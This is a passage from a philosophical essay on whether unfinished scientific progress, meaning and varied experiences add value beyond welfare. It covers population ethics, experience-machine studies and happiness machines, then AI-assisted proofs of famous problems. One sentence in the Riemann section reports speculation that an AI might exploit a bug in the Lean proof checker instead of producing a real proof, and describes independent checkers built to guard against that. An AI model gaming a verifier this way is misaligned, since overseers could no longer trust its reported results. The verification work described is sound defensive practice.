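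Knutzen starts from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's 1978 remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, with some of its long-term endeavours incomplete. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference. Knutzen looks for a reason that other people should accept too, partly because many philosophers think extinction would be bad but doubt that adding happy people makes the world better, so they can't explain its badness by the happy people who would be missing. Knutzen suspects that the missing welfare is part of the explanation and proposes unfinished business as another part.

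Other philosophers have argued that extinction is bad because it would end what people want to preserve. Samuel Scheffler argues that we are attached to a human way of life and want the things we value to continue. Knutzen points out that a culture that stayed exactly as it is would satisfy most of that wish. Knutzen instead looks for value in development, which such a culture would lack.

This leads to a distinction between perpetuation-value and progress-value. Making art has perpetuation-value because it is worth continuing but has no final goal. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, so getting closer to it has progress-value. Progress has this value only if the goal is worth reaching, so a civilisation that had set out to count every grain of sand would have no reason to regret stopping halfway.

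Knutzen also distinguishes a future full of meaningful lives from a meaningful collective history. In one scenario, culture can develop no further a million years from now. People still have friends, make art and enjoy thinking about quantum physics, so their lives may be rich in meaning, but their history no longer progresses. A meaningful life is plausibly better for the person who lives it, whereas a meaningful history need not be better for anybody. In Knutzen's example, future physicists find a single theory of all the forces, and nobody's welfare changes as a result. Knutzen thinks it is obvious that the discovery would still be meaningful. If so, such cases could justify giving knowledge extra weight for its own sake.

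### Two futures with the same average welfare

Knutzen describes two choices in which progress competes with welfare. In the first, humanity either lasts a long time with little cultural achievement, or lasts a shorter time and reaches its full cultural potential. In the second, humanity has either a short future with a huge population and little progress, or a long future with a much smaller population and a great deal of progress. People are equally well off on average in all four futures, and in each choice the future with less progress contains more total welfare. Knutzen thinks someone could rationally choose the future with more progress.

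Invented numbers show how much that person would have to care about progress. Take the choice between a long future and a shorter one, and suppose that ten billion people live in each century. Let one unit be the welfare of one century's population. The long future lasts 10,000 centuries and completes a fifth of science. The shorter one lasts 6,000 centuries and completes all of it. Let *K* be the value of completing science, and suppose that partial progress counts in proportion, ignoring any tendency for later discoveries to be worth less:

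- long future: 10,000 + 0.2*K*
- shorter future: 6,000 + *K*

The shorter future is better only if 0.8*K* is more than 4,000, so *K* must be above 5,000. In other words, finishing science would have to be worth more than the welfare of 50 trillion people, which is half of all the welfare in the long future. That is a great deal to ask of physics. The requirement falls if the two futures are closer in length, and rises if they are further apart:

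| Long future | Shorter future | *K* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 6,100 centuries | 6,000 centuries | 125 |
| 10,000 centuries | 6,000 centuries | 5,000 |
| 100,000 centuries | 6,000 centuries | 117,500 |

People can complete science only once, so *K* has an upper limit, whereas total welfare keeps growing for as long as good lives continue. A long enough future of good lives would therefore outweigh any value someone gives to *K*. With the largest populations Greaves and MacAskill consider, unfinished science would barely affect a calculation based on the total view.

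People who reject the total view get a very different result. If a population's value is its average welfare, the two futures tie, and any *K* above zero favours the shorter one. The same holds for someone who thinks extra happy lives make the world neither better nor worse. So a person's view about population size may matter more here than how much they admire science.

A similar conflict arises when a civilisation can finish science sooner by taking more risk. Suppose patient research would take 1,000 years, with a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Hurried research would take 500 years at 0.15 per cent a year, after which the risk would return to 0.1 per cent. Hurrying raises the chance of finishing science from about 37 to about 47 per cent, but reduces the civilisation's expected survival from 1,000 years to about 820. If population and average welfare are the same throughout,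 patience is better on the total view. Someone who cares only about completing science would hurry, as would anyone who thinks completing it is worth more than about 1,700 years of everybody's welfare.

A defender of the epistemic-growth view would probably side with the welfarist in opposing a shorter timetable, because it makes extinction more likely and extinction ends all chance of correcting mistakes. Someone who values completing science could therefore favor the opposite policy from someone who wants knowledge to keep growing.

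### Progress that benefits nobody

Knutzen anticipates the objection that progress would be pointless if it benefited no one. Suppose a great crowd of people pass light from one to the next in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody will ever see it from there and the people get nothing out of it. Knutzen agrees that they have no reason to do this, but holds that science is different because its goal is worth reaching and because people can take part in it, care about it and find meaning in doing so. In Knutzen's view, someone who still calls science pointless because it adds no welfare is only restating welfarism.

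That is fair, but a welfarist can equally say that Knutzen's confidence about the unified theory only restates the opposite view. Some of the differences between science and the lights also look like benefits to people, since taking part in a worthwhile project plausibly makes a life go better. A science that none of its participants cared about and that gave their lives no meaning would more closely resemble the lights.

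It is also hard to imagine scientific progress that leaves welfare unchanged. In *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, Kauppinen (2022) argues that understanding fundamental matters is good for a person whether or not it makes them happy. He gives the example of children kept in ignorance by a cult, who may be content, and may even by luck pursue worthwhile aims and succeed, but whose lives still lack something important. If this is right, the physicists who find the unified theory are better off for understanding it, and so is every student who learns it from them. Total welfare can then stay the same only if something else gets worse. Readers who picture the discovery but forget the offsetting loss will find Knutzen's example more convincing than they should.

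Kauppinen holds that how people inquire matters more for this part of their wellbeing than what they inquire into. People in a society that discovers nothing new could therefore gain much of the benefit by working carefully through old physics, although newer physics would give them a deeper picture of the world. Anyone who thinks that advancing the frontier of knowledge matters in itself still needs something like Knutzen's argument.

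Supporters of that argument also have to say how much progress is worth, and Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, doubts that they can. Fanciullo is criticizing philosophers who think humanity's survival has some value beyond the welfare of future people, but the objection also applies to Knutzen. It uses a sequence of cases that starts with humanity continuing indefinitely and everybody's life barely worth living. The lives are then made slightly worse, one at a time, until every one of them is barely *not* worth living. Fanciullo assumes that survival is better than extinction at the start of this sequence and worse at the end, so it must stop being better at some point.

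If it changes as soon as total welfare falls below zero, the additional value was no greater than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If it changes later, any point seems arbitrary. A defender could say that survival and extinction are only roughly comparable in the middle of the sequence, much as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. Fanciullo replies that the region of rough comparability must also end somewhere, and that this point would be just as arbitrary.

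This shows that we don't know the weight of the additional value, not that it has none. Hedonists similarly struggle to say how many hours of mild pleasure make up for an hour of agony, and few of them conclude that agony doesn't count. The objection is still awkward for a strategist, because Knutzen leaves open how to trade meaning against welfare. Someone who can't say whether *K* is closer to 50 or 50,000 can't choose between the 10,000-century future and the 6,000-century one. They can use progress to choose between futures with some confidence only when the futures are nearly equal in welfare.

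### Adding up excellence across people

Knutzen treats science as the achievement of a group. In a relay race only one runner crosses the line, but the whole team wins, and Knutzen sees no reason why a team can't include people who died centuries earlier. Perfectionists more often begin with the excellence of individual lives, in which case they need a rule for combining many lives into one score. Suppose we could measure how much excellence each person achieves, and compare three societies:

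| Society | Total | Average | Peak | Total of squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 50 people at 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 99 people at 1, one at 100 | 199 | 1.99 | 100 | 10,099 |

Consider three societies: a large one of modest achievers, a small and talented one, and one with a lone genius. The first has the highest total achievement, the second has the highest average, and the third has the highest peak, however little everybody else in it achieves. Ranking societies by their total has the same drawback for excellence as it has for happiness, because enough people who can barely play the piano will outweigh any number of great composers.

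The last column follows an idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism, that a gain should count for more the higher a person already stands. Squaring the scores is one simple way to do this while still giving everyone some weight. With these numbers the talented society ranks first, but cubing the scores would put the genius first. The ranking depends on how steeply the weights rise, and perfectionists have no agreed way to choose that number either.

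Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, a Portuguese translation of a 2007 essay, attributes the peak rule to Nietzsche, reading him as saying that everyone should aim to make the best individuals as excellent as possible. *Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) disputes this on textual grounds and treats Nietzsche's perfectionism as the outlook of a "noble type" of person, not a goal for everybody. Much of the argument about his elitism concerns a passage, quoted by John Rawls, in which Nietzsche tells the reader to live for "the rarest and most valuable specimens". According to *Nietzsche's Cultural Elitism* (2016), egalitarian readers prefer to translate the German *Exemplare* as "exemplars". An exemplar could be someone other people learn from rather than someone they exist to serve.

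Whatever Nietzsche meant, the peak rule oddly gives us no reason to want humanity to continue if the greatest person who will ever live has already died. Parfit's second group avoids this only because its members expect the highest achievements to come later. A perfectionist who counts only the first time anyone reaches a given height is in a similar position. So is Knutzen, who values a theory's discovery but would see no further progress in rediscovering it.

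The peak rule also leads to a Nietzschean challenge to effective altruism, that comfort is a poor aim for a civilisation. On this view, a life gets its worth from contributing to a great culture, either directly or by supporting those who create it. A donor persuaded by this would rather search poor countries for the next Einstein than pay for health alone. They would take opera houses more seriously as a cause, and farm animals much less seriously. They could still support some efforts to reduce suffering, because the eradication of smallpox, for example, was itself a magnificent achievement that took science and worldwide cooperation.

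Most people will find the disregard for ordinary suffering hard to accept. If only peaks count, a ruler who works thousands of labourers to death on a great monument has done no harm that the monument must outweigh. The total and average rules also allow this if the labourers had little prospect of excellence and the monument is impressive enough.

Nietzsche thought that great achievement requires great suffering, but it matters who suffers. Parfit mentions the novelist George Eliot, who knew that she was successful but was always dissatisfied with her work. She could reasonably decide that her novels were worth her own unhappiness, but nobody could make that kind of decision for the labourers.

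Perfectionists can avoid such conclusions by treating excellence as one value among several and adding rights that limit what anyone may do to promote it. They may also count self-direction as an excellence, which, as Hurka observes, gives them a reason to protect liberty. Another advantage of science, which Spinoza saw in understanding generally, is that one person's grasp of a theorem takes nothing away from anyone else's. But laboratories, salaries and years of training are scarce, so spending on frontier research can still leave other people with less.

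This objection applies less to Knutzen than to the Nietzschean. Knutzen acknowledges that people have sometimes sacrificed others' worthwhile projects for science, and treats such conflicts as questions of justice. Knutzen also allows that welfare might almost always outweigh progress. Someone who gave science a modest *K* would therefore never have to approve of the monument. The elitism objection is decisive against making peaks of excellence the only standard, but it is much weaker against giving discovery a small extra weight.

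### After the last discovery

Knutzen accepts that if humanity completed all its worthwhile goal-directed projects, the value of finishing them would no longer give a reason to prevent extinction. The same would be true if our ancestors had never started any. This sounds like a serious defect, because killing off a contented civilisation would surely be bad even if its physicists had nothing left to discover. Knutzen answers that extinction can be bad for several reasons, and the loss of future welfare would still be one of them.

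In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2025), Masny replies that Knutzen concedes too much. Knutzen draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf, who holds that a person's life gets its meaning from actively engaging in worthwhile projects they care about. Masny asks what follows if a history gets its meaning in the same way.

The projects Wolf considers worthwhile include making art and improving the lives of people and animals, as well as adding to knowledge. Nobody can finish art as a whole, even though builders can finish a single work such as the Sagrada Família church in Barcelona. Moral projects also need constant work. Most countries have outlawed slavery, for example, but it survives in many places, and people have to keep enforcing the laws against it. A civilisation that had completed science would therefore still have meaningful things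 to do, and extinction would still deprive it of them.

Knutzen claims that moral goals give no reason to keep humanity going. On this view, feeding the hungry may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but only something like the search for intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason for humanity to continue. Masny's examples make this hard to believe. Abolishing slavery seems at least as good a candidate for a meaningful collective achievement as finding aliens.

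Masny also denies that a project has to be under way already. On Wolf's account, a person who drifts through life without caring about anything has a reason to take something up. Likewise, a species that had never attempted science or art would have a reason to begin, and so a reason to survive long enough to do it.

The last disagreement is about whether it matters how lives and progress are spread over time. Knutzen objects that welfarists who count only the sum of good lives would prefer one enormous generation to a trillion smaller ones if the sum were higher, and thinks that collective meaning gives history a shape that such sums ignore. Masny compares a future in which humanity completes science in fifty years with one in which it takes five thousand. The same number of people take part in both, with equal commitment, but more of them work at once in the faster future. Masny thinks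 the two futures are equally meaningful. We might prefer steady progress to a single leap, but a welfarist could equally prefer happy lives spread evenly over time.

If Masny is right, extinction deprives us of future meaning in much the same way as it deprives us of future welfare. Knutzen could avoid this conclusion by denying that histories and lives get their meaning in the same way, but would then need a new account of collective meaning and an explanation of why the two differ. Masny's version is more plausible about the contented civilisation. It also requires people to engage in the work, which would matter if machines made the discoveries.

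However, Masny's version makes it harder for completing science to outweigh a longer future. If art and moral effort add a tenth to the value of every century in the futures of 10,000 and 6,000 centuries, the longer future gains 1,000 units and the shorter one 600, so *K* must exceed 5,500 instead of 5,000. A defender of the shorter future could reply that meaning doesn't accumulate like this. Wolf thinks a person needs enough meaning in life, not as much as possible, and Masny leaves open whether a history could also have enough. If it could, 10,000 centuries of art might be no more meaningful than 6,000, and *K* would again only have to exceed 5,000.

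## A future filled with happiness machines

Knutzen compared futures in which people are equally well off on average. Designers of digital minds, conscious beings that run as software, need not keep average welfare equal. They could look for the kind of mind that gets the most pleasure from each unit of energy and copy it for as long as matter and energy last. Suppose they fill the reachable galaxies with such minds, which feel constant bliss but never choose, learn or change.

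Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss happiness machines in "No Easy Eutopia", a 2025 essay arguing that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the value people could achieve. A hedonist who accepts the total view should think a future filled with them is close to ideal, while an objective list theorist could think it wastes most of the value that the galaxies' resources could have produced.

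### Why theories of wellbeing come apart

At present, hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists agree on most practical questions. They all want to cure malaria, because sick people suffer, fail to get what they want, and lose time with their friends. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this agreement will probably not last. Health and wealth are means to almost any end, but once everybody has plenty of both, people will turn to the ends themselves, on which the three theories disagree much more.

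Once people can design minds, the best design depends on the theory of welfare. A mind built purely for pleasure might settle into an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. A desire theorist would see little value in such a mind, because it would have so few desires to satisfy. A desire theorist might instead build minds with many strong desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that there be more than ten stars. Those minds would get everything they wanted but might feel no pleasure, in which case a hedonist would see no value in them.

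The objective list theorist's ideal minds would understand the world, run their own lives and have real friends. They would need memory, senses and companions, all of which use energy that could have produced more pleasure. If such a mind needs ten times the energy of a happiness machine and feels the same pleasure, a hedonist will think nine-tenths of the achievable value has been lost. If happiness machines fill the future instead, the objective list theorist gets the pleasure but loses the knowledge, friendship and autonomy.

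Hedonists would also disagree with each other. Forethought points out that two people who both accept classical utilitarianism still have to agree on which physical structures produce pleasure and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. This gives a hedonist a strong reason to do research first. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that her design feels anything. If she builds at once, she can expect 80 per cent of the achievable value. If she can use 1 per cent of the resources to settle the question and find a design that works if this one doesn't, she gets 99 per cent.

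In her view, the research stops being useful once it has answered the question. A defender of the epistemic-growth view would ask how she could know that the question has been answered. Victims of past wrongs often exposed them by protesting, but designers could build minds that never complain. Happiness machines built this way would not report it if their bliss were shallow or absent.

### The experience machine

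Philosophers have long used Nozick's experience machine to argue that pleasure is not all that matters to a person. In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, the user forgets having entered. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines and offer them to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. If hedonism is true, people should accept. Most say they would refuse, and many philosophers have concluded from this that contact with reality is good for us in itself.

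That conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, so it weakens if something else explains the refusals. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested one alternative, status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In a 2010 study, he told students that they had been living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave it. He told some that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the rest nothing about their real lives.

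Only 3 of the 24 students in the prison group chose reality. The encyclopedia gives this 13 per cent as the result for the reversed machine in general, but a hedonist would also choose the machine over prison, so it shows little about bias. The Monaco group is more informative, because students were about as likely to choose a life of wealth as one they knew nothing about. When another version stressed that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent preferred to stay in the machine. The groups were small, but the results are hard to explain if most people care greatly about reality for its own sake.

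Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, ran a larger test on first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand. Each student read one of seven scenarios. With Nozick's original, 66 of 79 preferred reality. Weijers then removed possible distortions one at a time: first by rewriting the scenario to cut irrelevant worries, then by asking what a stranger called Boris should do, and finally by adding that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, gives the size of each step:

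| Scenario | Prefer reality | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 84% | – |
| Rewritten, choosing for oneself | about 68% | 16 points |
| Choosing for Boris | about 56% | 12 points |
| Boris has already spent half his life in a machine | about 45% | 12 points |

Only the last step directly neutralises the status quo, and it accounts for 12 of the 40 points, or three-tenths of the shift. An earlier run found the same 12-point gap, with 60 per cent recommending the machine when Boris had divided his life and 48 per cent when he had not. People may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. If the switch to a stranger also reflects only status quo bias, the bias accounts for six-tenths of the shift. Even after the last step, 45 per cent choose reality.

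The philosopher Basil Smith suggested instead that people refuse to change lives because they would lose their families and homes, which would be a sensible reason rather than a bias. Weijers later asked 140 American online workers about a machine that simulated everyone they knew, and 42 per cent said that accepting would be best for them. A second group of 101 read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent accepted. Much of what looks like attachment to reality is therefore attachment to particular people. De Brigard still stresses bias and, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

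Many refusals also come from people who don't accept the terms of the thought experiment. In Weijers's test, 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's machine resisted a stipulation, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. A study by Guido Löhr found some failure of imagination among 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople, so philosophical training evidently doesn't help much.

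Newer versions try to avoid these problems by comparing a real life with a simulated one that feels exactly the same. In a test by Richard Rowland, more than 90 per cent of participants said that a stranger should choose the real life. However, they could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Anyone with even the slightest doubt about hedonism should also pick the real life, since it feels just as good.

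The experiments have shown that the experience machine is not a quick refutation of hedonism. They are less informative about a galaxy of happiness machines, because those minds have never had another life and so have no family to leave behind and no status quo to prefer. Nobody deceives them, either. In that respect they resemble people who take an "experience pill", which changes how they feel without changing what they perceive. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with such a pill, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent.

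But people who accept Nozick's machine are also choosing more than bliss. Weijers's version offers striving, grief, a feeling of making one's own decisions, and conversations with improved versions of one's friends. The happiness machines have none of these. They are more like the long-lived oyster in the thought experiment that tests Bentham's hedonism, but with more intense pleasure. A person could gladly enter the experience machine and still think that filling the universe with happiness machines would be a terrible mistake.

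### How value grows with resources

Theories of value also differ in how much value they assign to additional resources. On the hedonistic total view, twice as many happiness machines are twice as good, so returns are roughly linear even at the scale of galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that mass-produced digital minds could collectively draw vast benefits from fairly small amounts of resources. If so, a hedonist will always prefer using a star to power such minds over leaving it to light the sky.

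Knowledge of physical law probably behaves differently. If there is a final set of fundamental laws, a civilisation that has found them gains little by building another thousand particle accelerators. Mathematics will not run out of theorems, because one can always ask about larger numbers or stranger structures, but new results won't necessarily stay as valuable. For example, adding a pair of thousand-digit numbers for the first time produces new knowledge of almost no value.

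If a civilisation gives only 1 per cent of its resources to inquiry, the knowledge it loses depends on how important discoveries increase with resources. Suppose it has 10²⁰ stars and devotes 10¹⁸ of them to inquiry. If discoveries increase in proportion to resources, it gains 1 per cent of the achievable knowledge. If each tenfold increase in resources yields the same number of discoveries, it gets 18 of the 20 possible increases, and so 90 per cent of the knowledge. If important discoveries eventually run out, it may still make nearly all of them.

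Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, treat happiness and knowledge as two goals that an advanced civilisation might have. They are trying to explain why we see no aliens. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the surrounding temperature, and the universe is cooling. A civilisation that wanted as much computing as possible might therefore "aestivate", or sleep through the hot season, and use its energy later. They estimate that it could eventually do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy. For either goal, they expect total value to rise with resources, possibly more than proportionally.

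Even if waiting yields much less than that, distance affects the two goals differently. A mind in one galaxy can be happy whatever happens in the next. But if knowledge is valuable only when a whole civilisation shares it, spreading beyond a large cluster of galaxies is worth much less, because cosmic expansion eventually cuts off all contact between clusters. Even within a cluster, a message could take 326 million years to cross, so a civilisation whose thinkers needed to hear about each discovery before making the next would work extremely slowly.

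Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations would lose little by sleeping, since they have mostly "seen it all", and automated explorers could report anything new when the sleepers woke. Sleeping makes sense for someone who cares about the eventual amount of happiness or knowledge, but it should worry a defender of the epistemic-growth view more. The sleepers would leave machines to stop younger civilisations from using up the resources, and those machines would enforce the plan for hundreds of billions of years while nobody was awake to reconsider it.

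### Dividing the galaxies between two views

If one view needs only a small share of the galaxies and another can use everything, their supporters may be able to make a deal. Suppose that a group devoted to bliss and a group devoted to knowledge are heading for a contest over the reachable galaxies, which each has an even chance of winning outright. The bliss group scores one point for each per cent of the resources. The knowledge group has sharply diminishing returns, and scores 100 × *s* / (*s* + 0.05) points when it receives *s* per cent:

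| Share for knowledge | Knowledge group's score | Bliss group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67 | 99.9 |
| 1% | 95 | 99 |
| 10% | 99.5 | 90 |
| 50% | 99.9 | 50 |

If they fight, each group has an even chance of getting nearly 100 points or nothing, so it expects about 50. If the knowledge group settles for 1 per cent, it gets 95 points and the bliss group gets 99, so both do far better than by fighting. They don't need a common scale, because each group compares the deal only with what it expects from fighting. That is an advantage over one person who is unsure which view is right and has to weigh the two against each other.

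The deal depends on the threat of losing everything. If each group already held half the galaxies securely, the knowledge group would have 99.9 points, and giving up 49 per cent of the galaxies would only reduce its score, so it would need something else in return. Forethought notes that groups may value different places and materials, or differ in how long they are willing to wait. The knowledge group might give up billions of ordinary stars for access to a few rare objects that it wants to study and that the bliss group would otherwise burn for fuel.

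The deal also depends on diminishing returns. If mathematics went on producing equally valuable results forever, 1 per cent of the resources would give the scholars only 1 point, and they would do better to fight. An even split would give each side 50, no better than the contest. The two sides could then gain only by using the same resources for both aims, for example by creating minds that are both very happy and very wise. Both groups would prefer such minds to a contest if they achieved 80 per cent of the possible bliss and 80 per cent of the possible mathematics, but not if they achieved only 40 per cent of each. Forethought doubts that hybrids would do well enough when both views have linear returns, because the most efficient design for each is likely to be very specific.

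The bargain also depends on political assumptions. Both groups must still have power when they bargain, which they won't if one ruler has already taken control. The agreement has to be enforceable across galaxies, although Forethought thinks superintelligent systems could guarantee that contracts are kept. Neither group can find the other's future abhorrent. A perfectionist who found the happiness machines degrading would count 99 per cent of the galaxies as a loss, rather than as neutral. Threats could also ruin the bargain. A group indifferent to animals could threaten to torture them unless its opponents made concessions, and the world might then be worse than if the groups had never met.

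It is also unclear whether anyone would use galaxies to make others happy. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, while their wealth of around $16 trillion would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Personal comfort has diminishing returns, which might lead people to give more away as they grow richer, but other selfish desires can have linear returns, such as wanting ever more statues or blissful copies of oneself.

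Someone who put the growth of knowledge first would also object that the deal sets aside 1 per cent of the galaxies for research but provides no way to correct mistakes. If the scholars discovered a century later that the happiness machines felt nothing, an iron-clad contract would stop them from acting on the discovery. Such a person would want a right to reopen the agreement, but that right would make the agreement less valuable to everyone who signed it for certainty.

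### Variety and the saturation view

Welfarists who dislike the happiness machines don't have to become perfectionists. In a 2026 draft for Forethought, developed with Christian Tarsney, MacAskill argues that the problem is the copying. On his "saturation view", the measure mentioned earlier, lives add less value the more they resemble others.

MacAskill first shows why ordinary theories favour copies. If everyone in a world of excellent and very different lives were raised to the level of the best-off person, while their lives stayed as different as before, that would surely be an improvement, since many would gain and nobody would lose. Replacing them all with copies of that best-off person would then leave everyone's welfare level the same, so on a theory based only on welfare levels, the two worlds are equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world.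 To avoid this conclusion, MacAskill gives up "formal welfarism", the assumption that welfare levels are all one needs to know to compare worlds.

He replaces it with something like a map of every possible kind of experience. Each good experience lights up its own spot on the map and the spots nearby, and happier experiences give off more light. But each spot has a maximum brightness, and extra light adds less as the spot approaches that maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness of the map, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

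MacAskill illustrates this with a simplified map of nine squares in a three-by-three grid. Welfare spreads equally over a square and its neighbours, and a square that receives *x* units has brightness *x* / (*x* + 1), which never quite reaches 1. Suppose we have enough resources for 36 units of the most efficient kind of bliss, which sits in the middle of the top row. It lights that row and the one below, or six squares, and each receives 6 units:

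6 × 6/7 ≈ 5.1

Now suppose we spend half the resources on a very different kind of experience, in the middle of the bottom row, which yields only half as much welfare for the same cost. The top row then receives 3 units per square, the middle row 4.5 and the bottom row 1.5:

3 × (0.75 + 0.82 + 0.6) ≈ 6.5

Total welfare has fallen from 36 to 27, but the world is better. No amount of the first experience alone could have made it this good, because the value of six squares never reaches 6.

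The full theory would need trillions of trillions of squares. MacAskill also suggests that brightness should rise almost in proportion to welfare until a region becomes very crowded. The saturation view would then give nearly the same answers as the total view for populations like today's. The two views would differ mainly for a civilisation able to make astronomical numbers of near-identical minds. Because of the ceiling, a tiny chance of an enormous population can't outweigh every other consideration, as it can in Tarsney's calculation.

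The view is close to welfarism because it holds that nothing has value unless somebody fares well. But it can rank two worlds differently even when their inhabitants are equally well off, which a strict welfarist may reject. It is less closely tied to knowledge, since a civilisation would have to explore to find out which experiences are possible but could then produce them all without learning anything more. MacAskill prefers to count experiences, and on that version a simulated discovery that felt exactly like a real one would add just as much value. Anyone who thinks actual discovery matters would have to count achievements or knowledge as well, which he also allows.

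Readers of MacAskill's summary on the Forethought post raised several objections. One suspected that we dislike the world of copies only because we imagine being bored in it. MacAskill had tried to answer this by asking whether you would choose to relive one perfect experience forever, without ever getting bored, or to have a variety of wonderful ones. The reader replied that nobody can really imagine endless repetition without boredom. This doubt is serious, much like the one about Ross's imaginary worlds, and MacAskill's question about a single life doesn't fully remove it.

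Another reader objected that a deep and happy life could be worth almost nothing because similar people already exist in a distant galaxy that we will never observe. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only when vast numbers of close matches exist. He thinks that if trillions of exact replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed, it would be quite natural to prefer creating something new.

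MacAskill considers suffering the strongest objection to his view. If bad experiences saturate too, additional suffering matters less when there is already a lot of the same kind. In the nine-square example, the first 18 units of a given torment subtract 4.5 from the value of the world, and the next 18 subtract only about 0.64, or a seventh as much, even though the second group of victims suffers exactly as much as the first. MacAskill could avoid this by letting suffering add up without limit, but then the slightest risk of a sufficiently terrible future would outweigh any achievable good.

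### When nothing offsets suffering

Some welfarists accept something like that last conclusion. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, and the strictest hold that no amount of happiness makes up for suffering. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks it would be immoral to make happy people happier by making somebody else miserable, and that a good theory of populations should not favour such exchanges. Many proofs that no satisfactory theory exists assume the opposite, so he thinks they pose no problem for views like his. On the strictest version, discovery can't compensate for suffering either, so even a complete physics would not make up for one life of torment among the people or animals its research had harmed.

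On the view that only suffering counts, a galaxy of flawless happiness machines is exactly as good as an empty one, but flawed machines could make it worse. If designers make 10³⁰ minds and only one in a billion billion malfunctions and suffers, there will be 10¹² miserable beings. A discovering civilisation of ten billion people, with one life in a thousand full of misery, contains ten million. Its failure rate is vastly higher, but someone who holds this view would prefer it by a wide margin.

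Many people will reject the strictest version because it implies that an empty universe is better than a flourishing one with a single miserable life. A milder version, on which suffering counts for more than happiness, avoids this implication. But the choice then depends on how much more suffering counts and on the failure rate, which nobody knows for minds that don't exist yet.

Suffering-focused welfarists can still value knowledge as a means, since better science might cure chronic pain or reveal whether a digital mind is suffering. Unlike the scholars, they have little use for a share of the galaxies, so they could give up their whole claim in return for strict limits on how everyone else designs minds. The bliss group might agree readily, because a suffering mind is a failure by its standards too. But anyone who wanted more concessions could threaten to create suffering minds, and if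 they carried out the threat, no amount of bliss elsewhere would make up for it by suffering-focused standards. Forethought concludes that preventing such threats is worth great effort and sacrifice, since they would make the future much worse according to most of the views it considers.

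## AI-made discoveries and the range of research

One group in the bargain over the galaxies wanted its share for knowledge but never said what would count as knowledge. Mathematicians had to think about this question in late 2026, when AI systems settled two famous problems within two weeks. One proof is millions of lines long and nobody has read it in full, while the other is five pages long.

### The two problems and their solutions

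The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which become rarer, but irregularly, among larger numbers. As Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), Bernhard Riemann connected this pattern in 1859 to what is now called the zeta function. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. For a trillion, the estimate is about 38,000 higher than the true count of 37,607,912,018. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, so at a trillion it can't exceed about 1.1 million. Computers had found no exception, but for more than 160 years nobody could prove that none exists.

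On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked on for months with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge supplied the starting idea, an analogy with a known argument for a simpler, related problem, and Claude did much of the later work in areas he knew less well. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

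The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Alpöge published no readable version. He first said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he later called that figure a joke, and the real one is about 60,000. Reading it at ten pages a day would take more than sixteen years.

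The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The independent checkers guard against a bug in Lean itself. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people had begun to wonder whether it might be easier for an AI to exploit such a bug than to write a real proof. Breitner had never seen a model do this unprompted, but had just built a checker and proved that it can't accept a false proof.

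The invariant subspace problem is harder to picture. When a ball spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar is true in a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. Take any rule that moves the points of such a space while respecting addition and scaling, and that never stretches lengths by more than some fixed factor. Must there be a smaller flat piece of the space, larger than a single point, that the rule maps into itself? (The exact question concerns closed subspaces of separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert spaces.)

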